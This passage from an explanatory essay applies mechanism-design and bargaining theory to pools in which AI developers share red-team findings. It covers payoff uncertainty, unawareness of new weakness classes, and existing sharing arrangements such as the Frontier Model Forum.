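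The pool could make its agreement conditional on all three joining, so that a refusal brought everyone's payoff to 0. But as with the admission lottery, the other two would want to go ahead without a developer that refused, and a developer that foresaw this would refuse. Keeping some of the benefits for members is more reliable. If an outsider gained less than 9 from each member's testing, it would get less than 18 by staying out, and all three would join. A pool can share fixes and test suites with members only, but it can't stop outsiders from benefiting when members' testing prevents an accident.

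## When developers do not know one another's payoffs

The terms in the running example depend on figures that a real developer would keep confidential. Developer 2 is unsure only whether Developer 1 has high or low exposure. It can settle on a contribution of 45 because it knows that joining is worth 90 to Developer 1 in the first case and 30 in the second.

In Myerson's theory, four things are common knowledge: the types each player might have, the decisions each coalition could carry out, what every decision is worth to every type, and what every type believes about the other players' types. Everyone must know these things, know that everyone else knows them, and so on. In the earlier example of balanced payments, sharing a fix costs its owner 0 or 80, and the fix is worth 20 or 100 to the recipient. A recipient that values the fix at 100 and reports this truthfully always gets it and pays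 40 for that report. This leaves it 60, before a separate payment that depends on the owner's report, which the recipient can't influence. If it instead claims a value of 20, it pays nothing for its report but gets the fix only when the owner reports a cost of 0. If the owner is equally likely to report either cost, lying leaves the recipient an average of 50 before the separate payment.

But suppose the recipient suspects that half of all owners with a cost of 80 will report 0. It then expects a report of 0 in 75% of cases, so the lie is worth 75, which is more than it would get by being honest. An owner with a cost of 80 would report 0 if it thought the recipient was more than 87.5% likely to report 100. The recipient's honesty therefore depends on what it thinks the owner believes about it. Two developers with accurate figures for each other's payoffs could still fail to report honestly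 if they weren't sure of each other's beliefs.

### Why a shared prior matters less

The players don't all need the same prior. As explained earlier, a designer can give everyone a common prior by rescaling the payoffs of any player whose beliefs differ. The axiom of *probability invariance* justifies this step. It requires two games to have the same solutions if the products

pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(d, t)

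are the same in both for every player, decision and combination of types. Myerson's two-person solution satisfies the axiom, and so do the M-solution and Salamanca's S-solution.

The disagreement still affects the bargaining. Suppose Developer 2 pays the Tester 15 whenever Developer 1 reports low exposure. Developer 2 thinks the chance of a low report is 20% and expects to pay 3, while the Tester thinks it is 50% and expects to receive 7.5. Once the designer has given the Tester the common prior, each dollar that Developer 2 pays after a low report counts as 2.5 dollars for the Tester, so the designer can't assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

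Developer 2 and the Tester also have a reason to bet on the result. Developer 2 is indifferent between paying a fixed fee of 3 and paying 15 after each low report, but the Tester much prefers the second arrangement.

The designer also has to get the products right, and can't work them out just from a price that a developer has agreed to pay. A developer that pays 20 for protection against a leak may think a leak 10% likely and expect it to cost 200, or think it 20% likely and expect it to cost 100. Suppose new evidence then appears that is three times as likely if a leak is coming as if it isn't. Protection is now worth 50 to the developer in the first case and about 43 in the second. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* warns of a similar problem in insurance. An insurer that attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to a client may respond to new information with a policy that the client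 accepts but that no longer gives the client the right incentives.

The half-admission terms depend very little on beliefs. Developer 1 knows its own exposure, so the odds don't affect whether it gains by lying. They affect only Developer 2's expected payment, which is 45 times the probability of high exposure. The terms remain the M-solution as long as the probability of low exposure is below two-thirds. Above two-thirds, Developer 2 would do best with the single price of 30, and a coin toss between that price and free entry amounts to a price of 15 whatever Developer 1's exposure. A designer who is unsure of the odds therefore only has to judge whether the probability of low exposure is above or below two-thirds.

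### What one wrong payoff can do

Payoffs are another matter. Suppose joining is worth 80 to a Developer 1 with high exposure, and Developer 2 wrongly believes it is worth 90. Under the half-admission terms, that type gets 80 − 45 = 35 by reporting honestly and 0.5 × 80 = 40 by claiming low exposure, so it lies. Every report is now low, and the pool admits Developer 1 free half the time. Developer 2's expected receipts fall from 36 to 0. The expected total gain is

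0.5 × (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80) = 35,

although the developers could have had 70.

If the true value is V, Developer 1 gets V − 45 by being honest and V/2 by lying, so it does at least as well by being honest only if V is at least 90. Any overestimate of the value therefore means that the terms give Developer 1 a reason to lie. At a true value of 89 it gains only 0.5 by lying and might not bother, but if it does lie, Developer 2 loses everything, just as it would at 80.

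An underestimate does much less harm. If the true value is 100, the high type gets 55 from honesty and 50 from lying. Developer 2 still receives 36 on average, though it could have asked for 50 and received an average of 40. Misjudging the low type's value also has little effect on honesty. If joining is worth 25 to that type instead of 30, a half chance of free entry is worth 12.5, and the type still has no reason to claim high exposure and pay 45.

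### Why efficient terms leave no margin for error

Efficient agreements are fragile in this way whenever the need for honesty limits what the players can achieve. As with the half-admission terms, their most important honesty constraints hold with exact equality. Each of these constraints compares two payoffs that the designer had to estimate, so an error in the wrong direction makes lying the better choice.

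In a larger pool, such errors are more likely to lead at least one developer to misreport. Suppose each of six developers has one binding honesty constraint, and the designer is as likely to overestimate the crucial payoff as to underestimate it. If the errors are independent, the probability that all six report honestly is only 1 in 64.

### Building in a margin

The simplest fix is to lower the contribution for high exposure from 45 to 40. Honesty is then at least as good as lying for any value of at least 80, because 80 − 40 = 0.5 × 80. If the value really is 90, Developer 2 receives 32 instead of 36. The total gain stays at 75, because the high type receives the 4 that Developer 2 gives up.

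The pool could instead keep the contribution at 45 and lower the low type's chance of admission to 7/16, which is low enough that a high type with a value of 80 would still report honestly. Developer 2 still receives 36, and the low type bears the loss from the margin. Its payoff falls from 15 to about 13, and the total gain falls by about 0.4.

The single-price terms avoid the problem because Developer 1 does not have to report how much it values joining. The high type joins for 30 whether joining is worth 80, 90 or 200 to it.

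| Terms | Lowest high value at which they work | Developer 2, if the high value is 90 | Developer 2, if it is 80 | Total gain, if it is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-admission terms | 90 | 36 | 0 | 35 |
| Contribution lowered to 40 | 80 | 32 | 32 | 67 |
| Low type's chance of admission lowered to 7/16 | 80 | 36 | 36 | 66.6 |
| Single-price terms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Join for 90 or stay out | 90 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

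The single-price terms do depend on the low value. If joining is worth only 25 to the low type, it will refuse to pay 30. The developers then lose 0.2 × 25 = 5 of a possible 77, and Developer 2 receives 24 instead of 30. This loss is much smaller than the loss from an error in the high value under the half-admission terms, because the high type still pays 30. A price of 25 would guard against the error and reduce what Developer 2 receives by at most 5.

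### Which payoffs rivals can estimate

The high value is also much harder for a rival to estimate than the low one. A developer that has found only minor weaknesses joins mainly to save testing work. Its rivals do similar work with similar engineers and computers, so they can probably estimate these savings from their own budgets. The gain to a developer with a serious weakness depends on the weakness itself, which its rivals haven't seen, and on which customers would leave if it became public, what the company has promised them in contracts and what its lawyers expect in court. The half-admission terms therefore rely on the high value, which Developer 2 is least able to estimate, while the single-price terms rely on the low value, which it can estimate fairly well.

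Two other payoffs are probably at least as hard for rivals to estimate. One is the harm a developer would suffer if a report led a rival to accelerate, which is K in Ding's model of public warnings. This harm depends on how far ahead the developer is, which is hard to judge if its most advanced models are unreleased. The other is what a developer could do about a weakness on its own, which depends on research it may not have published. A developer's costs and prices are easier to guess roughly, and some of its incidents become public.

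A developer could state its own figures, but it would have the same reasons to misreport them as to misreport its findings. If Developer 1 had a high value of 90 but convinced Developer 2 that the value was 80, its contribution would fall from 45 to 40.

### Adding the unknown payoffs to the type

Harsanyi's answer to the common-knowledge objection was that whatever the players don't know about one another's payoffs can become part of a player's type. If Developer 2 thinks the high value is equally likely to be 80, 90 or 100, the game has four types of Developer 1, one low and three high, and the designer can solve it by the same steps as before.

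Without a Tester, the solution is again a coin toss between the contracts the two developers would choose. Developer 1 would join free. Developer 2 would charge 80, because all three high types would pay that, and would receive 64 on average. At 90, a third of them would refuse, and it would receive only 48 on average. The coin toss therefore admits the high types for an average contribution of 40 and admits the low type free half the time. These are the repaired half-admission terms, with a contribution of 40. Treating the uncertainty as part of the type gives the same margin a cautious designer might have chosen by hand.

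In this larger game, the old contribution of 45 still partly works. Only the type with a value of 80 would lie, and Developer 2 would still receive 24. The earlier calculation showed a total collapse partly because it assumed that all developers with high exposure have exactly the same value. In a pool with many members whose values differ, a small error would lose only a few contributions.

Greater uncertainty favours the single price. If the three possible high values were 60, 90 and 120, admitting the low type free half the time would bring Developer 2 at most 24, whatever contribution it asked of the high types, while the single price of 30 would still bring in 30.

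Harsanyi's approach works only if the larger game is itself common knowledge. Developer 1 must know that Developer 2 considers 80, 90 and 100 equally likely, Developer 2 must know that Developer 1 knows this, and so on. If the developers are unsure about this too, the designer can add their beliefs to the types, then their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In general, no level of this chain follows from the levels below it. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that the process can be completed. They constructed a set of types that covers every coherent chain of beliefs, so the common-knowledge assumption no longer excludes anything the players might believe. But this set is infinite, and Myerson's guarantee that a solution exists covers only finitely many types, so in practice a designer has to stop adding beliefs at some point.

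Even a short version of the chain quickly becomes unmanageable. The earlier pool of six developers had 729 combinations of types. If each severity level could go with any of three payoffs, there would be 531,441 combinations. If each developer could also hold any of three views about its rivals' payoffs, there would be about 387 million. The designer would have to supply a probability and a full set of payoffs for each combination.

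### Rules that need less common knowledge

By contrast, Robert Wilson, who introduced the two cores described earlier, argued in 1987 that game theorists assume too much when they treat one player's beliefs about another's preferences as common knowledge. He thought the theory would become useful in practice only as researchers made fewer assumptions.

A fixed price is a simple rule that assumes little. In the example where the owner has a cost of 0 or 80 and the recipient has a value of 20 or 100, suppose they exchange the fix at a price of 10 whenever both agree. An owner with no cost will sell, and either type of recipient will buy, so the expected gain is 30. The best honest agreement for players who know the odds achieves 33.3, and a perfect one would achieve 35. The two developers therefore gain 3.3 less on average with the fixed price than with the best honest agreement, but nobody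 has to know anyone's beliefs, and neither side can gain by lying.

Economists call a rule *ex post incentive compatible* if honesty is best for every player whatever the others' types are, as long as the others are honest too. Sealing reports matters less under such a rule, because a developer that saw the others' honest reports before filing its own would still tell the truth.

In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) ask how much a designer loses by using a rule that ignores players' beliefs. Suppose a designer wants one particular decision for each combination of types and can achieve it under any beliefs by tailoring the payments to those beliefs. Bergemann and Morris show that if payments are unrestricted, a rule that ignores beliefs can achieve the same decisions. This equivalence can fail when payments have to balance, as they usually would in a pool without a reserve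 fund. A designer may then have to recalculate the payments whenever beliefs change.

Findings raise a more serious difficulty because what a finder knows can have several dimensions and affect the other players' payoffs. In *The Limits of ex Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved that with this kind of information, except in special cases, a rule without lotteries meets the ex post test only if it makes the same decision whatever anyone reports. Such rules therefore can't generally solve the earlier problem of sharing severe findings but not minor ones.

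However, the special cases may matter for a pool. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that the theorem requires at least two players to care about the choice between any two outcomes. If a single item is for sale and nobody minds who else gets it, only the buyer cares whether it gets the item or nobody does. Bikhchandani constructs useful ex post rules for such cases.

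For example, suppose two developers want the Tester's only free slot this month. Each privately knows the slot's value to its own business and has an estimate of how dangerous a weakness that both models share is. Both numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the slot is worth a developer's own business value plus the average of the two estimates. Suppose Developer 2 has a business value of 20 and an estimate of 40. Under Bikhchandani's construction, Developer 1 can buy the slot for 90. If Developer 1 has a business value of 60 and an estimate of 40, it buys because the slot is worth 100 to it. Honesty is best because the price depends only on what Developer 2 reports.

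The price is so high because Developer 1's willingness to pay doesn't reveal why it wants the slot. The slot may have a high business value for Developer 1, or Developer 1 may think the shared weakness is very dangerous, in which case Developer 2 should want the slot more too. At any price below 90, the pool could give the slot to Developer 1 when it was worth more to Developer 2. The rule therefore wastes some opportunities. If Developer 1's business value were 40 instead of 60, neither developer would get the slot, even though it would be worth 80 to Developer 1 and 60 to Developer 2.

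A pool could use such a rule to allocate testing slots or red-team time. The rule would work less well for fixes that help one competitor take customers from another, since the loser then cares who gets the fix. It also wouldn't work for a test suite that all members share. Bikhchandani notes that the general impossibility returns when there are public goods or when what one player receives affects the others.

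A designer could also settle for a weaker test, *posterior implementation*, which requires honesty to be each player's best choice given what the rule reveals to that player, rather than given everyone's full types. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which this weaker requirement avoids the impossibility result. The Tester may therefore do better to announce only its decision and keep the reports confidential.

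### Outside options that rivals cannot see

So far, the unknown payoff has been the value of joining, but a developer's alternative to joining may also be private. Suppose Developer 1 has high exposure and could fix its model alone for a net gain of 50. The half-admission terms give it only 45 for an honest report, so it would rather stay out. It would do better still by claiming low exposure. Half the time it would join free and gain 90, and half the time it would be turned away and gain 50 by fixing the model itself, for an average of 70.

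If Developer 2 knows about this alternative, it can adjust the terms. The most it could charge the high type is now 40, so a coin toss between that price and free entry gives an average contribution of 20. The high type then gets 70 whether it is honest or lies, but Developer 2's expected receipts fall from 36 to 16.

If Developer 2 can't tell which developers have the alternative, it can't offer the lower contribution only to them, because every developer with high exposure would claim to have it. Suppose a share r of the developers with high exposure could fix their models alone. If the pool keeps the contribution at 45, those developers claim low exposure and Developer 2 receives 36(1 − r). With a single contribution of 30, all developers with high exposure join honestly, since each gains 60, and Developer 2 receives 30. Developer 2 therefore does better with the single contribution if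 more than one in six developers with high exposure have the alternative.

Eric van Damme and Xu Lang study the general problem in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2025). In their model, both players know what every agreement is worth to each of them, but each player's payoff from failing to agree is private. Everyone also knows that some agreement is better for both than failure. If the players always reach an efficient agreement and their disagreement payoffs are independent of each other, the terms can't depend on those payoffs, because a player would claim whichever payoff brought the best terms, whatever their true payoff.

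For example, suppose developers A and B can gain 100 by pooling. Without an agreement, B would get 20 and A would get either 20 or 40. If B knew A's alternative, they might split the gain from cooperating equally, which would give A 50 if its alternative is 20 and 60 if it is 40. If only A knows, it will always claim 40. A can be given better terms for a better alternative only if the talks sometimes fail. For instance, A could get 50 if it reports 20, and 60 if it reports 40, but with a one-in-four chance that the talks collapse after a report of 40. An A with an alternative of 20 would then get 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 by lying, so it has no reason to lie. An A with an alternative of 40 gets 55. That is 5 more than if A got 50 whatever it reported, but B gets 15 less, so together they lose 10.

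Requiring equal gains for everyone would cause even more disagreement. An A with an alternative of 40 would have to end up exactly 20 better off than an A with an alternative of 20. The weaker type could get that advantage by reporting 40, unless that report always led to disagreement. Van Damme and Lang prove that when alternatives are independent and there is money to divide, a rule of equal gains always leads to disagreement, except possibly when both players have their worst alternatives.

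Correlation between the players' outside options makes no difference when there are two players, they can trade payoffs at a constant rate and every combination of outside options is possible. This is surprising, because if A usually has a good alternative when B has a bad one, B has some reason to believe A's claim. But since the players always agree, their outside options never affect what they receive, and whatever one gains from a report the other loses. Choosing what to report is therefore a zero-sum game, in which each player can guarantee itself a certain average payoff, say 50, whatever its true type. No type can average more than 50, because the other player would then average less than it can guarantee itself, so every type of both players averages exactly 50.

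The result also covers attitudes to risk. Suppose two players must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they can't agree. A more cautious player values the certain 25 cents more highly, so standard theories with full information give that player a better chance of the dollar. If each player's caution is private, but both are known to prefer a fair coin toss to not agreeing, any efficient agreement that treats them alike must be equivalent to a fair coin toss.

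The exceptions are fairly narrow. If exactly one of two developers always has the better alternative, the contract can let the talks fail whenever both claim it, so honest terms can favour the one that has it. Efficient terms can also depend on correlated outside options when there are three or more players. The same is sometimes true of two players who can't transfer payoffs at a constant rate, but only if each has at least three types. This could happen in a pool whose members contribute staff or data instead of money.

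Van Damme and Lang are pessimistic about bargaining theory because they see no good general solution yet for players who can't fully commit themselves. Myerson's two-person solution generally responds to private outside options, but only by sometimes wasting gains, which they think players free to renegotiate would not accept. They also question the standard advice to negotiators to improve their best alternative to a deal, since an alternative the other side can't see may not improve the terms. A developer that can fix its model alone would therefore have to prove it to get a lower contribution, and the most convincing proof would be to show the Tester both the fix and the weakness.

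## When a finding is of a kind nobody foresaw

A designer who doesn't know whether joining is worth 80, 90 or 100 to a rival can list all three figures as types. But this works only for possibilities somebody has thought of, and red teams look partly for failures nobody has thought of. Prompt injection, in which text on a web page takes control of a model that reads it, would not have appeared on a list of weaknesses written before anyone had described it.

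Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls this a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Developer 2 can lack information about Developer 1's exposure and still ask whether it is high or low, and estimate the odds. But it can't ask about a class of weakness it has never conceived of, or assign that class a probability, even a very small one.

### A type with no report of its own

Suppose Developer 1 has found a new class of weakness, and joining is worth 200 to it. Under the half-admission terms, it can report only high or low exposure. Reporting high gives it 200 − 45 = 155, and reporting low gives it 0.5 × 200 = 100. So it reports high, which is the most accurate report available, and contributes 45. Developer 2 receives what it expected and has no reason to suspect anything. But nobody names the new class, because the rule has no report for it. If Developer 2's model has the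 same weakness, Developer 2 won't know to look for it.

The main loss from the incomplete list is the finding itself, since the contributions might not change even if the class were on the list. Suppose everyone knew that Developer 1 had a 10% chance of having found the new class, a 70% chance of ordinary high exposure and a 20% chance of low exposure. Developer 2 would still do best by charging 90, which would bring in 72 on average, compared with 20 for a price of 200. The fair contribution would therefore still be 45. Charging 200 would be better only if the new class were more than 36% likely.

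If the Tester can confirm reports, Developer 1 has a reason to keep the class off the list. Under the confirmed-report terms, Developer 1 contributes half of what joining is worth to it. It contributes 45 if the Tester simply confirms high exposure and 100 if the pool learns about the new class, so naming the class would raise its contribution by 55.

### Why adding more types doesn't solve the problem

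Even the infinite set of types that Mertens and Zamir constructed covers only beliefs about possibilities already in the model. In 1998, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that ordinary models of knowledge can't represent unawareness.

Schipper gives a short proof. Suppose Developer 2 is unaware of the new class. It can never know that it is unaware of that particular class, so the statement "Developer 2 does not know that it is unaware of the new class" holds in every possible situation. In an ordinary model, players know everything that holds in every situation, so Developer 2 must know this statement. But a player that is unaware of something is also unaware of its own unawareness, so Developer 2 can't know the statement. An ordinary model can avoid this contradiction only if nobody is ever unaware of anything.

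*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) solves this by using several sets of possible situations, each described in a different vocabulary. Suppose a model may or may not have a familiar weakness, and may or may not have the new one. The richest vocabulary describes four situations, and a vocabulary without the new weakness describes only two. Deleting everything about the new weakness from any of the four gives one of the two. Developer 1 reasons with all four and knows that Developer 2 reasons with two. In Developer 2's vocabulary, the claim that the model has the new weakness is neither true nor false.

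Unawareness can lead people to sign agreements they would otherwise distrust. In an example from the paper, a company's shares are worth 100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower their value, and a buyer knows that an innovation might raise it. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. In Schipper's version, either event would change the value by 20. The owner, who thinks the shares are worth 80 or 100, is happy to sell at 100, and the buyer, who thinks they are worth 100 or 120, is happy to buy. If both had thought of both possibilities, each would have wondered why the other wanted to trade. Similarly, developers may all accept a pool's terms because each believes the others have overlooked something.

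### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose Developer 1 wants to sell its finding. Developer 2 can't tell what the finding is worth until Developer 1 describes it, but once it hears the description, it no longer needs to buy. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) identified this paradox in markets for information generally.

Arrow suggests that buyers may rely on the average value of similar past information. Suppose nine out of ten earlier findings were worth 5 to a buyer and the tenth was worth 105. The buyer would offer the average, 15. If disclosing the valuable kind costs the seller 50, only sellers of trivial findings will accept. A new class of weakness also has no earlier findings to average.

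A developer can give a finding away just by asking a question. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, point out that saying something "may or may not" be possible carries no information, because it rules nothing out, but can still make someone think of the possibility. If Developer 1 asked whether rivals' models might obey instructions hidden in a certain kind of file, the rivals' red teams would know where to look.

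One partial solution is for the developer that found the weakness to publish a summary that gives its severity but not the method. But the less the summary reveals, the harder it is for a buyer to judge the finding's value.

A trusted intermediary can do better. The Tester could try the attack on Developer 2's model and tell Developer 2 only that it worked in, say, 40 of 50 attempts. Developer 2 would then have a good idea of how much a fix is worth. The Tester would need a copy of the model whose logs Developer 2 can't read, or Developer 2 could get the attack from them.

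Members could also agree to pay after use. Suppose Developer 2 would lose 1,000 in an accident, and a finding lets it reduce the chance of that accident from 6% to 2%. The finding is then worth 40 to Developer 2, and a contract might require it to pay half of that. Developer 2 could claim that it already knew about the weakness, so members would need to deposit sealed, dated records of their own findings with the Tester beforehand.

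Such a contract gives the finder something like a property right, and Arrow thought property rights could solve only part of the problem. If one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, another may then think to test related metals, and it is hard to say what the second owes the first. Likewise, a developer that hears about an attack hidden in images may then find one hidden in audio.

Arrow also notes that information that costs nothing to pass on is best given to everyone free, though nobody then has a reason to produce it. When passing it on is costly, buyers should pay only that cost, but they still can't judge in advance what the information is worth to them. Arrow sees a strong case for centralized decisions in that situation. A pool could centralize by paying finders from a common fund, after the Tester has seen the finding, and giving the finding to every member free.

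### Relaying reports and letting members add to them

Pram and Schipper propose a mechanism whose designer doesn't need to know in advance what members might report. In a pool, it would work as follows:

1. Each member reports its type as it currently understands it, including any kinds of weakness that affect its payoffs.
2. A mediator lists every kind of weakness that anyone has mentioned and sends the same list to all members.
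3. Members add to their earlier reports to cover everything on the list, without contradicting what they reported before.
4. The mediator repeats the process until nobody has anything to add, then carries out the decision with the highest total value to the members.

The designer can't specify every decision in advance, but can commit to choosing the most valuable one and to a formula for payments.

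The payments have two parts. One follows the standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which makes members bear the effects of their reports on everyone else. The other is a bonus for raising awareness. An auction shows why the bonus is necessary. Suppose developers A and B bid for the Tester's only free slot, and the winner pays the loser's bid. The slot is worth 20 to A. B thinks it is worth 10, but would value it at 30 if it knew about a new class of weakness. A gains 10 if it says nothing, because it wins the slot for 10, but gains nothing if it mentions the class, because B then wins. A therefore keeps quiet and gets the slot, even though an informed B would value it more.

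Paying A for the benefit to the group would not always solve this. Suppose instead that the slot is worth 30 to A, and that B's value would rise from 0 to 20 if it knew about the class. A should get the slot either way, so the group gains nothing if A mentions the class, but the price A pays rises from 0 to 20. The bonus must therefore cover what A could lose by speaking up.

Under Pram and Schipper's assumptions, honest reporting is then each member's best choice at every stage, whatever the others do, and the process needs at most three rounds. One version never needs outside money, although it may collect more than it pays out. Pram and Schipper avoid Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result even though hearing of a new weakness can change the other members' payoffs. This is possible because a member can hide a class of weakness it knows about but can't report one it has never conceived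 of, so large enough rewards for reporting more are sufficient.

### What the mechanism assumes and gives up

The mechanism requires that members can pay each other. It also assumes that once all members are aware of the same possibilities, each knows how much it values every decision, regardless of what the others know. That is doubtful for red-teaming, because a member that discovers a new class of finding may also know how dangerous it is to the others. The mechanism could get that member to name the class, but the earlier problem of distinguishing severe findings from minor ones would remain.

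Pram and Schipper also acknowledge a shortcoming in their assumption that members understand their new payoffs as soon as they hear of a possibility. A developer might need weeks of testing to find out whether its model has a new weakness, so a pool would have to leave time for this between rounds.

Members may also regret joining. In the auction where A values the slot at 20 and B values it at 30, a bonus of 10 would be enough if the mediator knew those figures. B would break even, paying 20 for the slot and 10 to A. But the bonus has to cover the most A could lose under any possible values. If each developer could value the slot at anything from 0 to 50, the bonus would be 50, and B would pay a total of 70 for a slot worth 30. B would not have expected this when it joined, because it had never thought of the new class. A developer that suspects rivals know things it has never considered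 might refuse to join.

Pram and Schipper's version for procurement avoids this by having the buyer pay the bonus. For example, a government could buy a shared test suite from the developer that offers the lowest price and pay the bonus to whichever developer first raised a new issue, so that no developer could lose by taking part.

The bonus also creates a new kind of padding. Pram and Schipper's *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"* (2025) gives an example in which a bidder earns a bonus by adding that there may or may not be life on Mars. A modified rule pays the bonus only for possibilities that change which decisions are available or how much someone values one of them. But the original rule has one advantage, because it also rewards members for raising possibilities that seem irrelevant to them but may matter when combined with what another member knows.

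### Whether competitors would raise one another's awareness

In 1975, an engineer at Lockheed came across a Soviet mathematician's work on radar, which helped the company design a stealth aircraft. While Lockheed and Northrop competed for the contract, the US military kept Lockheed's design secret from Northrop. Pram and Schipper ask whether it would have been better to show each company the other's design and compensate Lockheed for revealing its technology.

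Lockheed would presumably have wanted compensation for future contracts too, but the bonus covers only losses within the mechanism. In the running example, Developer 1 loses 55 under the confirmed-report terms by naming the new class. If naming it also helped a rival win customers worth 30, a bonus of 55 would not be enough. The designer could add the lost customers to the calculation, but would have to estimate the kind of harm that is hardest for outsiders to judge.

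Developers might also gain by waiting. A developer gets the bonus only if it is the first to mention everything on the final list and no other developer does so in the same round. Suppose A and B have each found a different new class. If both report immediately, neither gets a bonus. If A waits while B reports, A can report both classes in the next round and collect the bonus. But if both wait, the process may end with neither class on the list. Pram and Schipper's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that members never suspect others of knowing about possibilities they haven't thought of themselves, and red teams surely do suspect this.

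### General duties and renegotiation

The contract could require members to report any serious weakness, listed or not, and to renegotiate when a new kind appears. A contract lawyer would probably not try to list every weakness.

In the running example, the pool could add a category for other serious weaknesses, which members would have to describe to the Tester. If the contribution stayed at 45, Developer 1 would get 155 whether it used this category or reported high exposure, so it would have no reason to describe the weakness. A discount of 5 for using the category would raise its payoff to 160. A developer with ordinary high exposure would also want the discount, but the Tester could see that its weakness was already on the list.

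Members may later disagree about whether a vague duty covered a particular weakness. Board and Chung (2022), in *Object-based unawareness*, use unawareness to justify the legal doctrine that courts should interpret ambiguous terms against whoever drafted them. If one large developer wrote the pool's definition of a reportable weakness, this doctrine would discourage it from leaving gaps that favor it. The doctrine would help less if all the members had drafted the contract together.

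Developer 1 will keep quiet about the new class if it expects renegotiation to raise its contribution from 45 to 100. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) studies a solution in which the old contract stays in force unless the person who revealed something new agrees to replace it. Suppose Developer 2 can adapt its fixes once it knows about the new class, and this raises the value of joining for Developer 1 from 200 to 240. A new contribution of 65 would then leave Developer 1 with 175 instead of 155, and Developer 2 with 65 instead of 45.

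Piermont proves that any procedure that gets an expert to reveal everything must be equivalent to one of this kind. So a pool that can't credibly promise to keep the old terms can't count on full disclosure. But the promise also gives the expert a reason to reveal things slowly. In one of Piermont's examples, a broker knows about both an investment and a currency risk that the investor has never considered. The broker's payoff is 1 for revealing both at once, but 3 for revealing the investment first and the risk later. A developer that described a new weakness piece by piece could leave other members exposed in the meantime.

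Piermont's positive results assume that only one side has something new to reveal. If each side knows of possibilities the other can't describe, generally no efficient procedure keeps both honest and leaves neither worse off. Developers with separate red teams are likely to be in that position.

A broad right to renegotiate would also undermine the half-admission terms, which work only if the developers don't reopen the decision to exclude a member. The pool could limit renegotiation to weaknesses that the Tester has certified as new.

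## Judging the sharing arrangements that exist

By December 2026, AI developers had tried two ways of sharing what they know about their models' failures, and two more were still at the planning stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a confidential exchange among six companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A coalition of technology companies has drafted a scheme for reporting incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards body of their own.

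None of these arrangements is a full pool, because no published terms set what members must contribute or the penalties for concealing findings. But a designer can still ask of them the questions that matter for a pool.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | OpenAI–Anthropic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is its status? | In use; latest public account May 2026 | Still a proposal in September 2026 | Reported plan; founders hope to launch by early 2027 | Finished; results published August 2025 |
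| Who is in? | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Nobody yet; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance behind it at launch | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other membership undecided | The two companies |
| What do members report? | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, voluntarily | Security incidents involving AI agents, and some near misses | Safety and security incidents, under rules not yet written | Results of tests on the other's released models |
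| Who checks completeness? | No published check | Victims may notice a missing report | Possibly certified auditors | The rival runs its own tests |
| What does a reporter gain or lose? | Rivals learn from it, but may use the information only for safety and security | Shared lessons, but no formal legal protection | Unknown | Learns of its own blind spots, in public |
| What does an outsider get? | Some guidance, perhaps published later | A warning if affected; public reports and tests | Standards it may have had no say in | The published results |
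| What happens to a new kind of finding? | Covered if it fits three broad categories | Covered if it causes an incident or near miss | Undecided | Testers can look for anything |

Most of these answers come from the organisers or from press reports about their plans. Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum, and could repeat some of the 2025 tests while the models remained available, but they have no way to verify what members have told each other in confidence, let alone what members have left out.

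### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities of concern, such as skill at developing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The announcement also mentions earlier trial briefings, but these concerned jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published themselves, and firms lose little by sharing such material.

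The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The update gives no figures. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, says that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures either.

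Those statements may well be true, but they would also be true of an exchange that left out the most important findings. Suppose a member holds a jailbreak that will be public within a month and a much more serious weakness that is unpublished. The member would lose 1 by sharing the jailbreak, and each of the other five members would gain 5. It would lose 60 by sharing the weakness, and each of the others would gain 20. If the member values the others' goodwill at 5, it will share only the jailbreak, although sharing the weakness would create the larger net gain (40 rather than 24). A count of shared items would not reveal this. The Forum could publish more useful figures without naming anyone, such as how many findings were severe, how many were unpublished, and how many members contributed at least one.

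Judged by the model, the agreement's strongest feature is its limit on how developers can use shared information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards and incident response, all restricted to safety and security. This limit should make reporting a weakness less risky, because a rival that copied the report into its marketing would break the agreement. The limit protects developers less well when they report a dangerous capability, because a rival that infers from the report that the sender is ahead can speed up its own work without visibly using the information.

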